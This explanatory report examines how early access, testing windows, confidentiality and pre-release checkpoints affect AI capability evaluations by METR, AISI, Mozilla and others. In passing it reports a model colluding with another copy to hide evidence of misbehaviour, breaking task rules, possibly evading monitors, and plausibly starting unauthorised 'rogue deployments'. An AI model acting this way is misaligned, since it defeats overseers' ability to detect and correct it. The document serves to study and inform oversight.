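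A run in which the model broke the rules is close to a missing result, because nobody knows whether it could have solved the task within them. The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours are therefore like the lower and upper bounds for ARC Prize's missing answers. A customer who needs work done within the rules should count these runs as failures. None of the three figures is a good measure of Sol's maximum ability, and METR considers none of them robust. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and task instructions may affect how often a model breaks the rules.

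METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is reasonable, but the judgement is less independent than readers might expect from an external evaluator, because the scores came from the developer. An evaluator who relies on the trend could also miss a model that departs from it.

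### Would more access have helped?

In these three evaluations, the main weaknesses came from the tests themselves. AISI's network lacked defenders because AISI had not yet built a range with them, which it now plans to do. METR had too few long tasks, and a longer window in March would have done little to fix that, because METR must pay several professionals for at least two working days each to time one 16-hour task. With Sol, METR had an unusually open view of the model but still could not settle on a score.

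In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, even though access to these models was unrestricted. If Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to everyone in April, many more people would have tested it, but METR would still have had only five tasks of 16 hours or more.

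Evaluators are also short of time and staff. METR says one time-horizon measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, though the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory finish in about a day. The test software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review runs that look suspicious. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it had no figures for other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

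Some questions do depend on access. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would want to know whether it had improved or had learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot answer this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

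### How deep access can go

Early access can give evaluators more than customers get. For Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint (the saved version it meant to release) and a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the unedited text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

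METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR planned the exercise around companies instead of product launches, so it could examine models that no customer had. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

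Each kind of deeper access removes a particular source of error. If a version of the model without safeguards fails a hacking task, evaluators can mostly rule out refusal as the cause, and the reasoning text can offer further clues. Some evaluators also want to see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model gives a dangerous short answer 1% of the time, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities would find it straight away.

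*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. It then proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, read its raw reasoning, switch off filters, use earlier checkpoints and a version without safety training | Broad topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, assertions about internal tests, how well safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
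| AL2 | Also train the model further on their own data, change how it picks words, and see log-probabilities | Also detailed descriptions of its internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is "black-box" access, in which evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. AL3 is "white-box" access, which should give the most accurate results but also makes it easier for somebody to steal or reconstruct the model. Charnock and colleagues think the developer can reduce that risk by keeping the model on its own servers and giving evaluators controlled tools. They think the leading companies could already provide AL2, the level in between. In January 2026, they knew of no case in which outside evaluators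 had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations but is less specific about access and information. The three levels are partly an attempt to work out what "appropriate" means. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's term "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative", though they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

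Evaluators often get much less time than the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, and used five tasks. A week is barely enough for one of METR's standard measurements even if nothing goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

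A short testing window widens the margin of error and also tends to make models look weaker than they are, because evaluators who run out of time to find good prompts and tools are more likely to miss an ability than to imagine one. To give them more time, the developer has to assign staff to help and may have to delay the launch. It may also keep changing the model during testing, so a longer test can end up covering a version it never releases.

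### Confidentiality and company review

In exchange for early access, evaluators give up some control over what they can publish. METR tested Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR says it had an informal understanding that these teams were checking for confidential information, not judging its views on safety. It reports that it "did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone" as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

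The terms have varied a good deal from one METR project to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a company document. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed less than three weeks later, and METR had far more access and somewhat better terms for it.

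| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Top internal models, raw reasoning, internal information | Could redact its own non-public information or leave without notice, but not block the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Final and less restricted versions, raw reasoning, some internal information | Had to approve the report |
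| Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model, for ten business days | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact |
| Anthropic's research pace, November | Internal data and staff, over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so and say whether it mattered |

METR has published unwelcome findings from reviews on such terms. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that risks from automated AI research were low. Among other things, it objected to a staff survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but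 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These cases show that a company with power over the text doesn't always use it to remove criticism. They can't show how often companies do, because a blocked review would be missing from the record. The four-company pilot has the same gap. Any participant could have left without METR telling the public, so readers can't tell from the report whether a fifth company joined and then left.

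METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it says this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although which company is ahead is one of the first things forecasters want to know.

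Money is a smaller worry. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free tokens. Twelve of the fifteen model evaluations it lists were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that let anyone download their models, so METR needed no permission to test them and no company had a say in what it wrote.

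Confidentiality rules also limit what evaluators can say between reports. METR (2026) describes rules under which staff refer to an unreleased model by an invented animal name, and only the researchers testing it may see its output. Staff must not comment on a developer based on non-public information. Confirming that METR lacks access to something also counts as a mistake, because it helps others guess what METR does have. The policy lists forecasting about such subjects on public prediction markets as an easy mistake. Evaluators therefore can't publicly correct a forecast that has moved because of a rumour about an unreleased model, even though they are the outsiders best placed to do so.

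### The redacted evidence on Anthropic's research

METR's November assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, something outsiders can hardly judge from a released model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and use of AI.

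The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that since October 2025 scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, it said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

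Data from unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that progress was otherwise unchanged. The internal data made that argument hard to maintain. METR's figure for models from all developers was only 1.4, but that gap may have other causes. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

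Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had given the public a more reassuring account. It stated that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. The two statements conflict less than they seem to. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, which is less than double. But a reader of the card would not have guessed that the total was close to 2. METR's ten-day test of Opus 5.5 could hardly have shown this, since it examined only one model, while the November team could follow a series of models and ask the people who built them.

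Readers of the November report cannot check most of this reasoning. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says Anthropic wanted to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster, which is plausible because any rival could use details of how to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents such arrangements as a substitute for publishing the information itself, with evaluators who have "employee-like" access seeing it and reporting reasoned conclusions.

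The tests were a smaller part of the problem here than in the earlier three cases, although METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with scores near the top of the scale. METR had seen much more than it could show. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

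For a forecaster, the figure of 1.9 is therefore partly a measurement and partly expert testimony. It deserves considerable weight, since METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate and disclosed its conflicts. But another team cannot repeat the analysis, find a mistake in the redacted part or apply the same method to OpenAI. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while having to rely on opaque judgement. METR says the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

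## How much do reports from early customers and reviewers tell us?

Companies with early access to a model use it to search their own code for flaws, programmers build products with it, and reviewers ask it about subjects they know well. Their reports describe real use, but a good result may depend as much on the user's skill and effort as on the model.

### Thousands of flaws in open-source software

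The largest set of such results came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws. Most partners had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave mostly totals, because describing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers.

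Anthropic gave more detail about a scan it ran itself on over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Six independent security firms, and Anthropic in a small number of cases, then assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and projected that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

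The projection assumes that the 4,450 unassessed flaws would prove serious at the same rate as the 1,752 assessed ones. If those 1,752 were a random sample, the projected total would be accurate to within about 120 flaws at 95% confidence, but Anthropic did not explain how it chose them. Without any assumption about the unassessed flaws, the total could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544. Neither extreme is plausible, but if the assessors started with the clearest cases and only 40% of the rest are serious, the total would be about 2,900.

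Some flaws skipped assessment, and not by chance, because the people who maintain certain open-source projects asked Anthropic to send them flaws straight away. Anthropic sent 1,129 this way, but the model had rated only 175 of them as high or critical, too few to change the projection much. The projection also leaves out the 16,817 flaws that the model rated as medium or low, so the true total is higher if the model underrated some of those.

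It's harder to say how much of this was new. Anthropic did not publish how many tokens or how much money and staff time the scan used, or say how many of the same flaws an older model would have found with the same effort. It acknowledges that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security tool used one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A fair comparison would run the new model and an older one on the same code with the same budget, and the assessors would not know which model reported each flaw.

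### Firefox before and after

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published figures that come closer to a comparison between models. In its April announcement, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), Mozilla said that its work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150, about twelve times as many.

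Mozilla changed its methods as well as its model between the two releases. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company started by fixing bugs that Anthropic had sent it in February. Its engineers then built their own harness, in which a model writes and runs test cases and can discard suspected bugs it can't reproduce. They tuned the harness using Opus 4.6, spread the work across many machines and connected it to their system for tracking and fixing bugs. All this was ready when Mythos Preview arrived. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques, but does not say how much each contributed.

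Mozilla's monthly figures help a little. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. April's total includes the 271 it had already announced, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models in the same harness, and a third from older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unexpected input until it breaks. Including the 271, Mythos Preview found about 308 bugs, while the other models found about 37. The harness can't explain this gap, since all the models used it. But Mozilla did not say how much computing each model got, and it may have given Mythos Preview most of it.

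Severity ratings may also be hard to compare between companies. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs (66%) as high severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Glasswing partner, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 (20%) were high or critical. The gap may reflect different rating rules as well as different code. Mozilla rates certain kinds of memory error as high severity without building an attack to prove the danger, and one such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 may therefore combine flaws that different companies would have rated differently.

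Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The Firefox result is strong evidence that AI can find many flaws of known kinds, but much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview can find flaws that human experts can't.

### One minor flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. He signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview but never got it, and someone with access eventually scanned curl for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg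 (2026) concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing".

One scan can't support such a broad conclusion, and Stenberg himself notes that the model may do better on other code. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier flaws were gone before Mythos Preview scanned the code. The scan also involved much less human effort than the search at Mozilla, where a large team worked for months.

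Stenberg's result is still a useful correction to Anthropic's account. The company's 22 May update cited only good results, from Cloudflare, Mozilla and the security company XBOW. It did not mention curl, although Stenberg had published his findings eleven days earlier.

In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl's maintainers a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers agreed that 41 were real problems, but they accepted only five as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. The service's success rate was therefore 91% if ordinary bugs count and 11% if they don't. The higher figure is close to the rate the assessors found in Anthropic's own scan. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figures for serious flaws, because the service had rated 44 of the 45 findings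 as low severity. Stenberg also doesn't know which model the service used, and curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

### The GPT-5 launch

Security flaws can be counted, but reviews of a chatbot rest largely on impressions. In August 2025, invited testers had a much better impression of OpenAI's GPT-5 than the public did.

About two weeks before the launch, OpenAI brought five developers to its headquarters for a "preview event". One of them, Willison (2025), disclosed that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement and a video release waiver. The five were paid for their time and spent a couple of hours trying the models while a professional crew filmed them. Other writers and company founders also had early access.

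On 7 August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence". Several testers agreed. Ben Hylak, another of the five, wrote in Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On* that it was the closest anyone had come to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The business professor Ethan Mollick called it "a big deal" in One Useful Thing's *GPT-5 It Just Does Stuff*. The economist Tyler Cowen was just as keen in *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025), but limited his praise to his own topics, such as an Irish coinage dispute of 1724. He considered it the best learning tool he had. Willison was more restrained, calling it his new favourite model but "not a dramatic departure" from earlier ones.

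The public was much less enthusiastic. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* describes users mocking the model and posting its simple mistakes in maths and geography. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* (2025) reports that users of the betting site Polymarket overwhelmingly expected Google to have the best model at the end of the month.

A fault on launch day caused part of the trouble. In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" was a set of models, some of which answered at once while others reasoned for longer. A program called a router chose between them for each question. The router was out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to a statement by Altman that Willison quotes. The fault explains a bad first day, but not complaints about answers that people got after OpenAI had repaired the router.

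Even when the router worked, it often chose a weak model, and this problem lasted longer. Before the launch, Mollick asked GPT-5 to write code that draws an otter using a laptop on a plane. About two-thirds of the time, it treated the task as easy and produced a poor picture. Paying subscribers could avoid this by choosing the stronger "Thinking" model themselves. Matt Shumer, a company founder with early access, wrote that he used it almost exclusively. Willison reports that, after the launch, Mollick pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on one well-known index at high reasoning effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort.

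Few ordinary users were getting the version that the testers liked. According to figures from Altman that Willison quotes, the share of people using a reasoning model on a given day rose from below 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. An accurate review of GPT-5 Thinking could therefore describe a model that 93% of free users didn't use that day. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching free users to a reasoning model automatically and gave them a fast model by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

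The testers also did different work from most users. Hylak tested GPT-5 mostly on programming and thought it was exceptional at that, but he found it worse at writing than GPT-4.5 and probably worse than GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users knew. He guessed that most people who weren't developers would "not get it for a few months".

Much of the anger was about OpenAI removing its older models from ChatGPT without notice, and had little to do with GPT-5's ability. Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. Testers who still had all the older models would have had no reason to foresee this reaction.

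Some people who chose the right setting were still unimpressed. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a large collection of reactions, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt tried both Thinking and the more expensive Pro version and saw at most a slight improvement over o3 in mathematics. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was "not noticeably better", unlike earlier ones. OpenAI had also spent years raising expectations. Mowshowitz thought the models were good but not great, and later argued in *GPT-5* that the botched launch was making people underrate them.

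Nobody has measured how much of the disappointment each cause produced. The difference in settings and tasks probably explains most of the lasting disagreement about what GPT-5 could do, because testers on both sides reported that it was strong with reasoning and on code but ordinary otherwise. The broken router made the first day worse. The loss of GPT-4o explains why people were so upset, but has little bearing on whether the praise for GPT-5's programming was right.

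Shumer changed his mind about GPT-5 before the launch, in its favour. He got access on 21 July and was disappointed at first. For about a week he thought it only marginally better than the model he had been using. Then he gave it the specification for a product whose prototype he had expected to take weeks or months, and an hour later he had a working version. A reviewer with only one afternoon would have published the first impression. But Shumer's second impression depends heavily on one striking success, and the time saved is his own estimate.

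### What shapes the reports

The companies that made the models chose both the GPT-5 testers and the Glasswing partners. OpenAI's five testers were all software developers, so their reviews understandably focused on code. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said that the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. The 10,000 flaws found by May are therefore little evidence of how the model would perform on the software that runs a waterworks.

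Many early users also have money at stake. Hylak's company, Raindrop, started offering some customers an agent built on GPT-5 on the morning his review appeared, and Shumer's company builds on models like it. People in this position have good reason to know whether a model works, and to want others to believe it does. Mollick says he takes no money from AI companies and doesn't show them his posts beforehand, though he signs non-disclosure agreements.

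Disclosure doesn't remove every influence. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* argues that taking part in a launch makes testers more enthusiastic, even if they sincerely believe it doesn't. The writer admits being much more excited while recording a podcast at a conference than on an ordinary call from home.

Under an embargo, testers agree to publish nothing before the launch. Their reviews all come out together, written before the testers can see how the model performs with millions of users or compare notes with anyone outside the group. Mollick finished his review before OpenAI had published any benchmark scores. Platformer's columnist thinks launch day is the worst day to review a model because too much is still unknown.

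Fear of losing access is the hardest influence to demonstrate. Mollick criticised the router, Hylak the writing, and Shumer the model's tendency to end searches too early, so early access did not silence them. But outsiders can't see criticism that a reviewer held back, just as they couldn't see a blocked METR review. Reviewers are also not always invited back. Willison got no early access to GPT-6 Astra a year later, though nothing suggests that his reviews were the reason.

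Customers may also keep quiet to protect themselves, since a company that has just found hundreds of serious flaws in its own product has little to gain from announcing it. The most detailed public account of Mythos Preview comes from Mozilla, which is unusually open about its bugs and so is not typical of the partners.

### What customers can see that a test can't

Despite these problems, customers can supply the long tasks that METR was short of. Mozilla had a whole browser to work on and several months to do it, and its engineers could follow each bug from discovery to repair. Anthropic's partners and the maintainers it dealt with found that repair was now the slow part. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send them fewer reports. A test that ends when the model finds the flaw would not show this delay.

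Real products also have defences, which AISI's simulated network lacked. Mozilla had earlier redesigned part of Firefox to block a known way of escaping from its sandbox, the sealed-off area in which the browser runs code from websites. As a customer with access to its own logs, Mozilla could see that the AI had tried that route many times and failed. This is rare public evidence of what stops such a model.

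How much outsiders can verify varies a great deal from one report to another.

| Report | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scan | Flaws that have a public advisory | How Anthropic chose the assessed cases, and the flaws still secret |
| Glasswing partners' 10,000 flaws | The few that partners have published | Most counts and ratings, and the claimed tenfold speed-up |
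| Mozilla's 271 bugs | The repaired code, the advisories and a dozen full bug reports | Which model found each bug, and with how much computing |
| curl's two scans | The full Mythos report and all 45 later findings | The exact settings, and the model behind the second scan |
| GPT-5 reviews | The same requests, tried on the public model | The version and settings that each tester had |

People could check GPT-5's reviews within hours because anyone could try the model. In May, nobody outside Glasswing could rerun Mythos Preview's searches for security flaws. That matters less than it would for most other claims, because once a maintainer publishes a flaw, any competent programmer can confirm it without access to the model that found it.

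The drawback is that public reports come late, because people who find a flaw customarily wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws that it counted as high or critical. The maintainers had patched 75 and issued public advisories for 65, which is less than 2% of the projected 3,900. A forecaster who counted only public advisories that month would have badly underestimated what Mythos Preview had found, but using the projection instead would have meant relying almost entirely on Anthropic.

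## Is the model tested early the same as the one released?

Evaluators and reviewers who get a model weeks before its launch often test an unfinished version. In November 2025, for example, AISI reported on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers keep working on a model after such tests and may release a rather different version under the same name, so the early score and the released model's score can differ even if both tests were done correctly.

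### What can change before launch

Developers save many checkpoints of a model during training. Later checkpoints have usually had more training, which tends to make them stronger overall but can make them worse at some tasks. Developers can also run an early version with far more computing per answer than customers will be able to buy, or train one version on practice questions from a well-known test and leave those questions out of another version's training. Before launch, they usually tune the model for chat, which may favour quick and pleasant answers over the highest possible score. They also add safeguards, which can lower the score on a hacking test.

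A model's published scores can still change on launch day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post that announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within about three hours, OpenAI changed Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2%. By the next day it was back at 4.2%. OpenAI also changed the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a maths test from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The company said most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, the software around the model and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that rerunning tests under different conditions takes little time and helps a company's marketing.

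Marketing can't explain one of the changes, though. OpenAI raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. OpenAI then said that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol, and that it might restore the lower score.

### OpenAI's o3 in two versions

The best-documented case dates from December 2024, when ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, which it now calls o3-preview, on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That version scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 scored 41%, 53% and 61% at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

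ARC Prize lists five differences between the two versions.

| Difference | o3-preview | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version from December 2024 | A different model |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Computing per answer | Up to 1,024 attempts at each puzzle | Less than the preview could use |
| Practice on ARC-AGI-1 | Trained on 75% of the public training puzzles | No direct training, though probably some indirect exposure |
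| Tuning | Before the product tuning | Tuned for chat and use in products |

ARC Prize measured the effect of only one of these, computing, and only within o3-preview. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview made six attempts at each puzzle in the limited run and 1,024 in the larger one. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the larger run gave the model more attempts but no more reasoning in each. The score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, at prices that ARC Prize updated later. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

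The preview's best score and the released model's score at medium effort differ by about 35 points. The extra attempts account for 12 of those points, which leaves about 23.

Some of those 23 points are probably due to computing as well. The released o3 gained 12 points between low and medium effort, a step that roughly doubled its cost per puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A little more computing can evidently raise the score a lot when the model is using little to begin with. The preview may also have benefited from training on many puzzles of the same kind, though it could not have memorised the 100 test puzzles from the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. They also can't separate the effects of the new model, the image input and the tuning for chat.

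The 88% was a real result, since ARC Prize ran the test itself, but customers could not use the tested system in either December or April.

### The same pattern in mathematics

OpenAI's maths results for o3 fell in a similar way, perhaps for simpler reasons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. In OpenAI's December demonstration, o3 solved just over 25% of them, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The released o3 solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

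Epoch AI had not taken part in OpenAI's test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. If the 290 included all of the 180, the different problems can't explain the whole gap. The released o3 scored 10% on the 290 problems, which is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were in OpenAI's set, it would have scored only 16% on that set.

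More computing power is a likelier explanation. Candid.Technology quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, saying that the model got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana. If the preview and the released model both scored about 10% with more ordinary settings, changing the model made little difference on this test. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, even the preview's lower score was well above the released model's best.

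Some people were suspicious because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50. That is a good reason to want an independent test, but a difference in the amount of computing used could explain the gap without misconduct.

These o3 scores can't be compared directly with newer ones, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. By September, Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the revised set. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness, but only 63% with the standard one. Different settings can still change a leading model's score by about as much as o3's fell.

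### A stronger Mythos Preview

The early version of o3 did better than the product, but an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview did worse than a newer one. In AISI's first test, the early checkpoint completed the simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt both times, so a larger token budget can't explain the improvement.

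Anthropic's partner companies in Project Glasswing already had the stronger version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says they received it on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Anyone who judged the version those companies were using by AISI's first results would have underestimated it.

With only ten attempts, luck could account for part of the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better on the 32-step attack about 18% of the time. On Cooling Tower, where successes rose from 0 to 3 in ten, the chance is about 11%. The two results together are more convincing than either alone, and other tests also favor the newer checkpoint. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that the newer version was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to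 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, and the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. A change of checkpoint under the same name therefore brought roughly four months of progress, though the margin of error is wide.

The shared name also confused a public argument. Some people said that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and that Anthropic was exaggerating. AISI's figures seemed to support them, since GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI concludes that these people weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the early version. It adds that several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, which hid the newer version's lead.

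METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview and Mozilla's count of 271 Firefox bugs also came from early versions, so they may understate what partners could do by April. An early score can be too high or too low. OpenAI had set up o3-preview to show what the model could do with enormous computing power, while AISI's first checkpoint of Mythos Preview was weaker than the one partners received.

### Picking the best of many private versions

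A developer may also have dozens of early versions and publish the score of only one. This happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. Voters should prefer a model about 64% of the time over one that scores 100 points lower, excluding ties.

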